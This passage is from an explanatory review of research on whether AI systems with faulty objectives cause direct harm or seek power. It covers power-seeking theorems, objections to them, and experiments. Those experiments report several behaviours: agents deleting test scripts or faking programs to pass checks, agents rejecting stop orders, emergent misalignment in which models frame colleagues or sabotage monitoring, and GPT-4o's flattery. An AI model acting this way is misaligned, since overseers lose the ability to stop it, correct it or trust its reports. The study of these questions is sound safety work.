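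With an efficient AI, the human should choose a proxy made of the attributes that currently give the most utility for the resources they use. At the start of the recommender example, a small amount of resources does seven times as much good when spent on revenue as on diversity, so revenue and engagement are the right things to maximize. Once all four attributes reach 5, spending on any of them is equally worthwhile, and the human should stop the system. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this approach increases utility as long as the AI changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. If the AI also keeps everything outside the current proxy unchanged, a sequence of well-chosen proxies leads to the best possible outcome.

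*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists this paper among works on limiting how strongly an AI optimizes, to reduce the risk from bad objectives. In the recommender example, stopping halfway would be enough. But somebody has to be able to stop the system, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that their interactive remedy works only if the AI doesn't hinder people from changing its goal. Like the fertilizer plant's controller, an AI that cared about its current goal would have a reason to hinder them. So even in a model of direct harm, the remedy depends on the AI not seeking power.

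### Whether these are the right conditions

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) accepts that maximizing a proxy often ends badly, but argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong to explain why.

It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee any harm. Neth imagines a world with two good things, happiness and beauty, where utility is their sum. Neither can fall below 0, and limited resources keep 2^happiness + 2^beauty at or below 20. The best available world has about 3.32 of each, for a utility of 6.64. An AI that maximizes happiness alone ends with about 4.25 happiness and no beauty. If the world began with 3 of each, utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If it began with 2 of each, utility rises from 4 to 4.25, and people are better off for having used the bad proxy. Compactness holds in both cases, but in the second there was less beauty to lose, so the gain in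 happiness outweighed the loss.

The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every case with a limit on how bad things can get. Neth rescales utility in the same example to lie between 0 and 1. Compactness then fails, but the AI still gives up all the beauty and misses the best world.

Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in the best world achievable with the available resources, at least one thing missing from the proxy is above its minimum. A proxy-maximizing AI then can't reach the best world. *Actual Balance* holds if something missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and every achievable world where that thing is at its minimum is worse than today's. The AI will then eventually make things worse than if it had done nothing.

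Neth illustrates this with a university department that measures research success by counting publications. At first the count encourages people to finish their work, but later they publish many versions of the same paper. Actual Balance holds if the department's current research is better than any number of papers with no significance, and in that case measuring success this way will eventually do damage.

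These conditions are easier to believe than compactness, partly because Actual Balance only requires us to rank worlds, without measuring how much better one is than another. But they support a weaker conclusion, since a world worse than today's might be only a little worse. To get from Actual Balance to a catastrophe, we would have to add that the missing thing can fall very far and that people can't do without it. That is plausible for breathable air but much less plausible for variety in a news feed.

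Neth also doubts the remedies. To choose the most worthwhile attributes at each stage, people would have to measure all of them, and they use proxies because they can't. The more modest suggestion, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is to stop whenever things seem to be getting worse and then look for a better proxy. People would need only a rough sense of whether things are improving, but in Christiano's slow story they lose even that. Chill optimization also requires an AI that lets people switch it off, which Neth thinks is probably easier to achieve than a perfect sequence of proxies.

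All these results are about the long run, and none of them shows how quickly an AI would do the damage. Neth notes that events outside the AI's control might keep it from ever finishing, but thinks it would be unwise to count on this.

### Ten units and two goods

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume the AI can reach any state of the world that resources allow, which in effect gives it control of everything. A smaller example, not taken from any of these papers, shows how much this assumption matters.

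People have ten units of a resource to divide between two goods, *a* and *b*. True utility is ln *a* + ln *b*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the last, and utility falls without limit as either good runs out. The best split is 5 and 5, which gives a utility of 3.22. An AI has the faulty goal of producing as much *a* as possible, so it puts every unit it controls into *a*. People see this and allocate the remaining units as well as they can.

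| Units the AI controls | Total *a* | Total *b* | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 3.18 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | no lower bound |

When the AI controls 2 units, people put 3 of theirs into *a* and 5 into *b*, and the faulty goal does no harm. It also does no harm if the AI controls any other number of units up to 5. Above 5, people can no longer make up for what the AI does, and the damage grows slowly at first and then without limit.

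These figures don't depend on how the AI came to control its units. Utility falls to 2.77 whether people hand over 8 units (direct harm) or hand over 2 and the AI takes another 6 (harm through acquired power). The two cases differ afterward, because people will find it easier to recover units from an AI that isn't guarding them.

The AI also gains nothing from a small theft. If it goes from 2 units to 5, people move their own units into *b*, and total *a* stays at 5. It gets more *a* only if it ends up with more than half of all the units. People's ability to compensate for a faulty AI therefore removes its incentive to take a little more, but it still has an incentive to take enough to pass half.

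The ruin in the last row depends on the logarithmic utility. If utility were √*a* + √*b*, the best split would still be 5 and 5, but an AI that controlled all ten units would lower utility only from 4.47 to 3.16. The example also assumes that people adjust perfectly. If the AI controlled 2 units and people carelessly split their 8 evenly, the logarithmic utility would be 3.18, so carelessness lowers utility only slightly while the AI controls little.

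### Power as average success

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) presents the best-known model of power-seeking. Its lead author, Alexander Turner, also proposed the catastrophic convergence conjecture. In the model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward for each state it visits. The agent's *reward function*, which lists those rewards, represents its goal.

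Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, on average across many possible goals. For each goal, they work out the most reward an agent could collect if it acted perfectly, and then take the average. In symbols:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can get starting from state *s*. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, because the agent can't change it. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values later rewards compared with earlier ones. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

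Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever and gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and remain there picks the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3. So the second agent has more power, even though neither has money or weapons.

Suppose an agent can either shut down or keep running. If it keeps running, it can finish in any one of three other end states. It cares only about the end state. If we draw its goal at random without favoring any of the four end states, each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent prefers shutdown one time in four. The other three times it keeps running, because it can't reach the end state it prefers by shutting down. With 99 other end states, it would prefer shutdown one time in a hundred.

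No goal in this example includes survival, but an agent that wants A and an agent that wants B must each avoid shutdown to reach its outcome.

Turner and colleagues prove a much more general version. Suppose one action leads to a set of possible futures, and another leads to a set that contains a copy of the first with the states relabeled. If we shuffle which states get which rewards in any reward function, at least as many of the shuffled versions favor the second action as favor the first. The proof also covers any belief about the agent's likely goal, because it shuffles the belief in the same way. Since a shut-down agent usually has only one possible future, most reward functions favor staying on.

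### Trained agents and other people

The original theorem is about *optimal* agents, which always find the best way to achieve their goal. Real systems learn by training and are never perfect, and Turner and colleagues left extending the theorem to them for later work. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that an agent only has to be *retargetable*, not optimal. Roughly, this means that changing the agent's settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. In the example with four end states, an agent that always chose its second-favorite would still choose shutdown only one time in four.

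This helps with imperfect agents, but it leaves open what goals a trained system has. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the theory to trained systems only insofar as they optimize the reward function they were trained on. A system that learned a collection of habits, or a different goal, might not optimize that function.

The theorem also doesn't cover taking power from people, since the basic model contains only one agent. An agent that stays on to reach state B may have no effect on anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to gather resources to the detriment of others, but they don't prove it.

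An older model does include people's resources. In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares divided an imaginary universe into regions, one of which is home to humans, as Thorstad (2024) describes in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. An agent can destroy orderly material in one region to get energy, and use that energy to create order in another. The agent gives each region a weight for how much it values that region.

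Suppose the human region contains ten orderly items, each worth 1 to the agent, and the agent could use them to create ten items elsewhere worth 2 each. It would give up 10 to gain 20, so it strips the human region even though it cares somewhat about that region. If the weights were reversed, it would bring resources into the human region from elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that even then it wouldn't leave humans alone, because it would rearrange their region to suit its preferences.

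Thorstad replies that designers choose the weights in this model, and nothing in it explains why they would give humans a low one. They might also build in a rule against trades that ruin a whole region, as many moral philosophers have proposed for people. This is fair, but a low weight is the kind of mistake that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study. A region with a weight of zero works much like an attribute missing from the proxy, and in both models the AI sacrifices it to gain more of something else. Whether the result is direct harm or harm through acquired power depends on whether anyone had put the human region under the agent's control, which the equations don't include.

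### Thorstad's objections to the theorems

In a 2024 paper, Thorstad made five objections to the power-seeking theorems. His June 2026 paper, the one with the bank robbery example, keeps two of them and develops a new one about shuffled goals.

Both papers object that the theorems don't establish what the argument for catastrophe requires, which is that AI systems would pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The theorems show that agents tend to keep their options open, which an agent with a harmless goal, such as saving the whales, could also do. Resistance to shutdown would make an AI that was already trying to take over harder to stop, but it isn't a reason to think an AI would try. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that disempowering humanity might even close off options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

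Both papers also describe a trick that Thorstad calls *Dreamland*. Designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If they split shutdown into nine such states in the example with A, B and C, a randomly drawn goal favors the harmless side nine times in twelve.

Defenders of the theorem then have two answers, and Thorstad thinks both weaken their case. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then the danger is easy to fix. Or they can say that a clever agent would see that the nine states are all much the same as being switched off. Thorstad finds this reasonable, but it implies that the number of states on each side is a poor guide to what an agent would do.

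A defender could answer that the imbalance in the real world doesn't depend on how outcomes are labeled. As Turner notes in his thesis, an agent can bring about far more outcomes if it gains power, and those outcomes really do differ. That seems right, but we still can't infer from it which outcome a trained system will care about.

Thorstad's strongest objection, in the 2026 paper, is that shuffling a goal's values doesn't show how training would assign them. A person who could help an old lady across the street, or rob, blackmail or murder her, might value these acts at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If we shuffle the four numbers among the four acts, helping her comes out best only a quarter of the time, just as shutdown did. Nobody would conclude that this person had a three-in-four chance of turning out a criminal, because upbringing doesn't assign values by shuffling them. Thorstad argues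 that training doesn't either, and that an AI with a reasonable capacity for moral learning and reasonable training data could reliably come to prefer shutting down to disempowering humanity.

The 2024 paper makes related objections. The theorems assume almost nothing about the designers, but we want to know what will happen after designers use their judgment. They also treat agents as wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to understand why they shouldn't. In 2026, Thorstad supported this last point by testing GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best available. When asked what it would do if its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it listed sensible strategies. When asked whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research, an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is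 decent evidence that such models understand what people mean. But Bostrom's smile-making AI might understand that too, and the 2024 paper distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation.

Thorstad concedes that some misspecified rewards and misgeneralized goals will probably arise and escape detection. In the 2024 paper, Thorstad concludes only that the existing theorems don't give the case for catastrophe strong direct support, and allows that better theorems or less formal arguments might still support it.

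Thorstad is probably right that a shuffled goal is a poor model of a faulty one. The recommender's goal included two of the four things its designers valued, which would be very unlikely for a random goal. But shutdown would still hinder the recommender's goal. For any particular faulty goal, we can ask whether more power would help achieve it and what else the AI is optimizing for, without counting all the goals the AI might have had.

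### When nobody can say which option has more power

Tarsney wanted a version of the power-seeking claim that didn't depend on the details of Turner's model. In a 2025 paper, Tarsney models an agent moving through a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. At each point, the agent can bring about certain *lotteries*, meaning sets of odds over the outcomes. The agent has more power at points where it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

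Tarsney then supposes that we know nothing about the agent's goals, except that it has some and pursues them rationally. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, the agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If a position improves the agent's odds whatever its goals are, as a large sum of money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and may accept some risk to reach it. With a little idealization, these results also cover survival and gathering information. An agent that survives can usually still choose to do nothing, so it loses no options by staying alive.

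But the comparison can fail when a choice involves giving something up, as most real choices do. In a game with four possible outcomes, for example, a "veto" lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving each of the other three with a 1/3 chance. A "boost" lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6.

| What the agent wants | Value of the veto | Value of the boost |
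|---|---|---|
| To avoid one terrible outcome (worth 0, the others 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| To get one wonderful outcome (worth 1, the others 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the veto, and one that is hard to please prefers the boost. Neither option gives more power in a sense that would let us predict the choice of an agent whose goals we don't know. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict such choices in every case.

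The difficulty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. An agent with absolute power could use the veto, the boost or anything better, so having it would serve nearly every goal. An AI with many rivals is harder to predict, because seeking power would be risky and would mean giving up other things.

Tarsney concedes that none of this shows an AI would want to disempower humans. In one of the paper's examples, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they would go along with any suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings without having taken it from anyone. Agents have reason to fight over power when they want different things and won't give way. Such conflict is likely between people and an AI with a seriously faulty goal, but Tarsney leaves a formal treatment to later work.

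Some agents might also have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to dislike power than to like it, so the general tendency to seek power would remain. But we do know something about real AI systems, because developers train them. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of future systems will look random, and thinks these systems could be predictably averse to seeking power, or aligned well enough for their power to be harmless.

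### How often either failure would happen

The one-in-four figure for shutdown is the share of randomly drawn goals that favor shutdown in a world with four end states. It is not a forecast, and it would change if we described the same world with five end states. To estimate how often real systems would resist shutdown, we would need to know what goals training produces and what the systems would have to give up or risk to resist. Tarsney says the most useful calculation would be how likely an AI is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would be very bad for it. Nobody has well-supported assumptions for this calculation.

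Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't give a rate for direct harm either. They prove that under certain conditions an AI with a partial goal eventually does damage, but they don't say how long that takes. They also don't estimate how often designers leave out something people can't live without, or how often anyone gives such an AI more control than the rest of society can make up for.

More realistic models might narrow these gaps, but Kovarik (2024) gives reasons to expect this to be difficult. It sets out five conditions that any model must meet to be informative about arguments for extinction from AI, and concludes that these conditions have important implications for how hard the risk is to assess. It also assumes arbitrarily powerful optimizers and takes no position on whether they are realistic. In the ten-unit example, this would be like starting from the last row of the table, although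 much of the disagreement is about whether an AI would ever get past the first row.

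## Experiments on whether faulty objectives lead AI systems to seek power

The mathematical models do not establish what goals training produces. Researchers can study this more directly by giving a system a flawed objective, or training it on one, and observing whether it uses only the controls it has or tries to gain more.

The best-known early results were direct failures. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing agent that was meant to finish the course quickly. The agent also got a reward for hitting green blocks along the way, so it drove in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly (Krakovna and colleagues, DeepMind, 2020). In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, people judged whether a robot was grasping an object, and the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to hold it. Neither system acquired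 resources or power, but the hide-and-seek agents in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) came closer to seeking power. Given only the game's simple objective, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get past obstacles. This is instrumental convergence on a very small scale. But the objective wasn't faulty and the boxes were there to be moved, so the agents took nothing that people had meant to keep from them.

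Older systems usually found exploits by trying things at random. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, recent language models often reason about how people will evaluate them and choose an exploit on purpose. Such a model might also work out that it would score better with more control over its evaluators, so the newer experiments are more relevant to whether AI systems seek power.

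### The boat race with language models

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rebuilt a version of the boat race for language models. They adapted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of tiny test worlds from 2017 in which an agent moves around a grid. In several of these worlds, the agent receives an observed reward, while a hidden score measures what the designers wanted. In the boat race, the agent earns its reward by crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the hidden score depends on its progress around the track.

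GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, ended one race by stepping on and off a single arrow tile. Its written reasoning mentioned that it had been going back and forth, but it carried on. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models from the Qwen family on the observed reward, and these settled into the same loop:

| Model | Behavior | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, after training | Loops on one tile | about 22 | about 0 |
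| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, without training on the race | Completes laps | 24 | 48 |

The observed reward was almost the same for a proper lap as for a useless loop. The trained models found the loop almost at once and never tried a full lap, so training had nothing better to reinforce. Çağatan and Zhao tried giving credit for individual steps, prompting the models to explore, letting them remember more of their past moves, and rewarding more varied output. None of these solved the problem.

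In another test world, the designers never want the agent to take a certain shortcut, but the agent is penalized for it only while a supervisor is present. All four large models that Çağatan and Zhao tested preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, which looks more like ignoring supervision than evading it.

The models had to guess the goal of each world because the prompts didn't state it. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. Not knowing the task therefore explains part of its failure, but it still did much worse than the Thinking version, which got no such hint.

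These are direct failures, and most of the worlds offered no power worth taking. One world contained an off-switch, and the result there shows how easily such tests can be misread. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an almost perfect safety score because it mistook the tile that could shut it down for something to collect and walked into it. Anyone who saw only the score might have concluded that the model was willing to accept shutdown.

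### Taking more than the task needs

Researchers also disagree about what should count as power-seeking. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with the earlier search for language in apes, points out that experiments often measure it by how readily a model evades human control or beats people by illegitimate means. For example, some models playing chess against a much stronger program changed the position of the pieces, especially after being told that they could not win by normal play. This gave them control they weren't supposed to have, but only over one game and only to win it, so it is at least as natural to call this specification gaming.

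Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, use a stricter definition. They count an agent as seeking power if it acquires resources, evades oversight or resists termination beyond what its task requires. They put seven language models in charge of an isolated Linux computer and gave them ordinary maintenance jobs, such as setting up remote logins or creating a user account. An agent that creates the account as asked would count as seeking power only if it also did something the task didn't require, such as giving itself permanent extra privileges.

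Each run consisted of ten tasks, with at most 25 turns per task, and the agent could see automatic test results as it worked. There were four versions of the instructions:

- The plain version contained neither a threat nor a warning.
- A second version threatened to terminate the agent if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests.
- A third told the agent that people would review its work for shortcuts.
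- The last combined the threat and the warning.

Every model did ten runs of each version, 2,800 tasks in total. An AI judge flagged 51 of these as power-seeking. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 40 of them, or 1.4% of all tasks. The judge also scored each model for specification gaming and for resisting a legitimate order to abandon its task.

| Model | Power-seeking, corrected rate | Specification gaming, average score (0 to 1) | Resisting a change of goal, average score (0 to 1) |
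|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.022 | 0.713 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0.027 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.28% | 0.089 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.084 | 0.340 |
| Grok-4 | 0.78% | 0.018 | 0.295 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 0% | 0.005 | 0 |

The corrected rates imply that more than half of the confirmed cases came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and many of those probably resulted from confusion. The model could see the names of later tasks, so it sometimes guessed what they involved and started on them without being asked. It exceeded its authority, but apparently because it misunderstood its job. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind would probably call some of these cases mistakes rather than misalignment.

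The threat of termination didn't make power-seeking more common. The judge flagged 14 tasks under the plain instructions, 7 with the threat alone, and 15 in each of the other two versions. The numbers are so small that the drop from 14 to 7 could easily be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat by going back to repair earlier tasks when its pass rate fell below 70%, and it openly described doing so. Azarm and colleagues call this self-preservation, but a conscientious employee might do the same after a warning, and the model never gave itself extra privileges or hid its actions.

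Specification gaming was about twice as common as power-seeking on the judge's average scores, mostly because of the two GPT-5 models. GPT-5.2 deleted the test script after struggling for 15 turns to set up a server. GPT-5-mini made a fake program that gave the answers needed to pass a test. For both agents, passing the tests was a faulty proxy that they could satisfy with access they already had. Grok-4 Fast rarely cheated, but it also gave up after four or five turns on difficult tasks and completed at most 43% of its work.

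This supports the view that present systems are more prone to direct failures than to attempts to gain power. However, the rate of power-seeking rose with difficulty, from 1.0% on tasks that took five turns or fewer to 8.7% on those that took 16 to 20. Agents that get stuck have more reason to look for other means, though some of the increase may come from Gemini's growing confusion on long tasks.

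The high scores for resisting a change of goal are harder to interpret. During some runs, the researchers sent the agent a security alert telling it to stop, with the correct authentication code. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts and GPT-5.2 rejected about 40%, generally on the grounds that the alert might be forged. This was somewhat reasonable in Claude's case, because the researchers could only send it the alert as an ordinary user message. Azarm and colleagues left these refusals out of their power-seeking rates, although their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination.

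Leaving them out seems reasonable if the question is what the agents were trying to do. An agent that doubts an order isn't necessarily trying to keep control, and people would want it to reject a forged one. But if the order is genuine, the agent has still kept running when it should have stopped. A plant controller that refused to shut down because it distrusted the manager's password could do as much damage as one that refused so it could ship more fertilizer.

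To check that their judge could recognize blatant power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. But reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks the judge had cleared, and the researchers assumed it was right about the rest. The true rate of power-seeking could therefore be somewhat higher.

The experiment cannot show whether a faulty objective causes power-seeking, because it had no comparison group with a better objective. A more informative test would give some agents an accurate measure of success and others a misleading one, then offer both groups the same chance to take extra access. The sandbox also contained little that would help an agent take over the world. Azarm and colleagues think agents may need days or weeks of work before instrumental convergence can appear.

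### When cheating spreads to other situations

The system administrators mostly misbehaved in ways related to their job. Learning to cheat might also change how a model behaves in unrelated situations. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave broadly.

An Anthropic team reported in 2025 that this could happen to models that learned to hack rewards in coding tasks. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They trained it on 103 coding problems with hints at two ways to cheat. The tests contained deliberate errors, so correct code could fail. For comparison, they trained other copies on a version of the problems with the loopholes closed.

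The copies that learned to cheat eventually cheated almost every time. Their misalignment in unrelated test scenarios also increased at about the same point in training as the cheating. Runs that never learned to cheat showed no such increase.

One scenario directly concerns power. The model works as an assistant at a trading firm that will expand its AI trading program if another human manager is caught breaking the rules, so the model could give the program more influence by falsely accusing a colleague. Another scenario tests whether the model will use improper pressure to stop the firm from introducing a system that could detect misalignment. The remaining measures come from conversations with an automated auditor and cover behaviors such as deception and helping with harmful requests. The overall score averages all ten measures, so an increase in it doesn't by itself show a greater desire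 for power.

Training had rewarded the model for passing a coding test, and more influence at a trading firm wouldn't help it do that. So ordinary instrumental convergence doesn't explain why learning to cheat on code would make a model more willing to frame a trader.

Jose and Stastny instead think that models learn from the text they read before this training that reward hacking goes with being a bad AI, so learning to reward hack makes a model more inclined to behave badly in other ways. Their best evidence is an experiment in which they changed how the training instructions described cheating. When they told the model that reward hacking was acceptable in this case, it still learned to cheat, but its misalignment score stayed close to that of models that never learned to cheat. The reward and the exploits were the same in both versions, so if the model had become misaligned because power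 was useful for getting reward, changing the description shouldn't have made so much difference.

They also tested whether they could create a new association by training the model on about 19,000 invented documents saying that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to cheat, its answers to ethical questions were based on consequences much more often. Learning to cheat had no such effect on a model that hadn't been trained on the documents.

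Removing an old association was harder. Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find bugs. After training on them, the model described reward hacking favorably, even when someone argued against it. But once it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in the original cheating runs. A model's statements about its values may therefore be of little use in predicting how later training will change it.

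Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, got less consistent results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four open models, two from OLMo 3 and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS. When the prompt described the exploits, all four learned to cheat under most training settings, but broader misalignment varied greatly from run to run. In one of the worst of these runs, a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model framed the colleague 27% of the time and interfered with the monitoring system 7% of the time. In a run with the smaller GPT-OSS model, those rates were 4% and 18%.

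A smaller OLMo model that had learned about the exploits from invented documents framed the colleague in up to 65% of trials. The comparison model had also drifted toward misalignment without any chance to cheat, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from reward hacking. Golechha and colleagues also found no measurable benefit from telling the models that cheating was acceptable. Some other attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reward hacking have produced almost none, even with a wider variety of exploits. So the effect occurs in some models, but reward hacking doesn't reliably make a model seek influence.

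Even when the effect appears, the scenarios give the model an obvious opportunity and a story that makes the next step easy to guess. They don't show that the model would look for power by itself or carry out a long plan to get it. If Jose and Stastny are right, the model may be acting out a familiar kind of character from text about AI. A model playing a villain could still do real harm if it had real access, and Amodei worries that models could learn rebellion from science fiction in this way. But the remedy might be to change what models associate with cheating as well as to fix the reward.

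### What reinforcement training does to talk of power

If optimization itself pushes models toward power, more reinforcement training should produce more signs of power-seeking. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* by giving the same 76 prompts to 16 versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, saved at different points in its training. GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed behavior associated with instrumental convergence, including avoiding shutdown, copying itself, deceiving people and pretending to be aligned.

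The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model received a reward when an automatic check confirmed its answer to a task such as a math problem.

| Point in training | Answers that met the test | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 19 of 76 | 25.0% |
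| After learning from pairs | 29 of 76 | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of RLVR | 35 of 76 | 46.1% |
| Step 800 of RLVR | 17 of 76 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 of 76 | 11.8% |

Most of the early rise came before RLVR began. The rate then went up and down until step 200, after which it fell well below where it had started. The rate for a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%, though Alparslan and colleagues didn't test the versions in between.

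The final drop in the smaller model is unlikely to be due to chance. Thirteen prompts that had produced such behavior at the start no longer did so at the end, while only three changed the other way. The height of the peak is much less certain, because a second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers at step 200, compared with 88% for the final model.

Alparslan and colleagues suggest that checkable tasks give a model little reason to gather resources or deceive anyone, because a math answer is right or wrong whatever else the model controls. This explanation is plausible and fits Carlsmith's view that the incentive to seek power depends on a system's goals and the period they cover. It also limits how widely the result applies, since the experiment doesn't test a badly misspecified objective, and nothing suggests that the model could have solved its training problems by taking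 over a computer.

The scores also measure written answers, so they aren't comparable with the rates for system administrators. Some prompts strongly encourage a bad answer. In one, the model helps run a climate conference that skeptics might disrupt, and the user asks for any steps that people might not immediately notice. A model can describe such a step without being able or inclined to take it. The researchers also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words. If later versions reason for longer, some may have reached the limit before giving a plan, which would lower their scores without making them safer.

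### Whether stronger models fail in a consistent direction

The arguments for direct harm and for harm through acquired power both depend on a system pursuing its faulty goal fairly consistently. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether strong models fail in this way or fail inconsistently. They ran the same model many times on the same task and divided its errors into *bias*, which stays the same across attempts, and *variance*, which changes. They call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*.

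For coding tasks, they measured which tests a program passed. In the simplest case there is one test, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The error is the average squared distance from 1, which equals the squared bias plus the variance.

| Attempts passed | Error | Bias squared | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
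| 9 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software problems and questions about AI safety. These models are now well behind the best available. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same problem were also more incoherent than shorter ones, though their scores were about the same, so the trend isn't only due to harder problems taking longer.

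Size had a less consistent effect. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they were about as coherent or slightly less so, but this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward a mathematical function's lowest point. As the networks got larger, they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at staying on course.

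They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would weaken the case for harm through acquired power more than the case for direct harm. To seize and keep power, an AI would probably have to carry out a long plan against people trying to stop it, and errors tend to build up over a long plan. By contrast, the fertilizer plant's controller could burst a pipe with one bad maintenance decision.

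But error-incoherence doesn't measure whether an agent has a plan. Suppose a pass means leaving a company's security controls alone, and an agent breaks through them in one run out of ten. The last row of the table describes this agent, so 90% of its error counts as incoherent. Yet it might have followed a careful plan from beginning to end in the run where it broke through. Rare attempts like this would matter a great deal if one success could give an AI lasting control.

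Random errors are also easier to reduce in some settings than in others. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers to the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. An AI that can rehearse a plan or check its work might get some of this benefit, but it can't average away the effects of an action it has already taken.

The experiments also largely leave out goal misspecification, the error at issue in this debate. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no meaningful reward misspecification, because a correct answer was what people wanted. They worry that when designers do reward the wrong thing, the resulting error would come to dominate as models improve and their other errors shrink. They therefore think their results make research on reward hacking and misspecified goals more important.

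Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that misalignment is already a serious problem in current models, and that it would be existentially catastrophic if nobody solved it. It attributes the problem mainly to poor rewards on tasks that are hard to check, where a model can learn to make its work look successful. Such a model could contribute to the slow failure Christiano describes without seeking power.

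## What incidents with deployed AI systems show

Since 2025, AI companies have reported many cases in which their systems did unwanted things to people and organizations. Unlike experiments, these cases have no comparison groups, but they involved real websites, money and users. Most came from companies' own tests or internal use rather than finished products, though OpenAI had released the flattering version of ChatGPT to the public. Some of the models used internally lacked the safeguards of the public versions, and their mistakes harmed outsiders because the models had access to the open internet.

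| Incident | What the system was working on | Did it stay within its access? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery by GPT-4o, April 2025 | Answers that earn high training rewards, partly from users' ratings | Yes | OpenAI withdrew the update within days |
| False police tip, July 2026 | Inventing example tasks for web pages and doing them | Yes | The police website marked the tip as spam |
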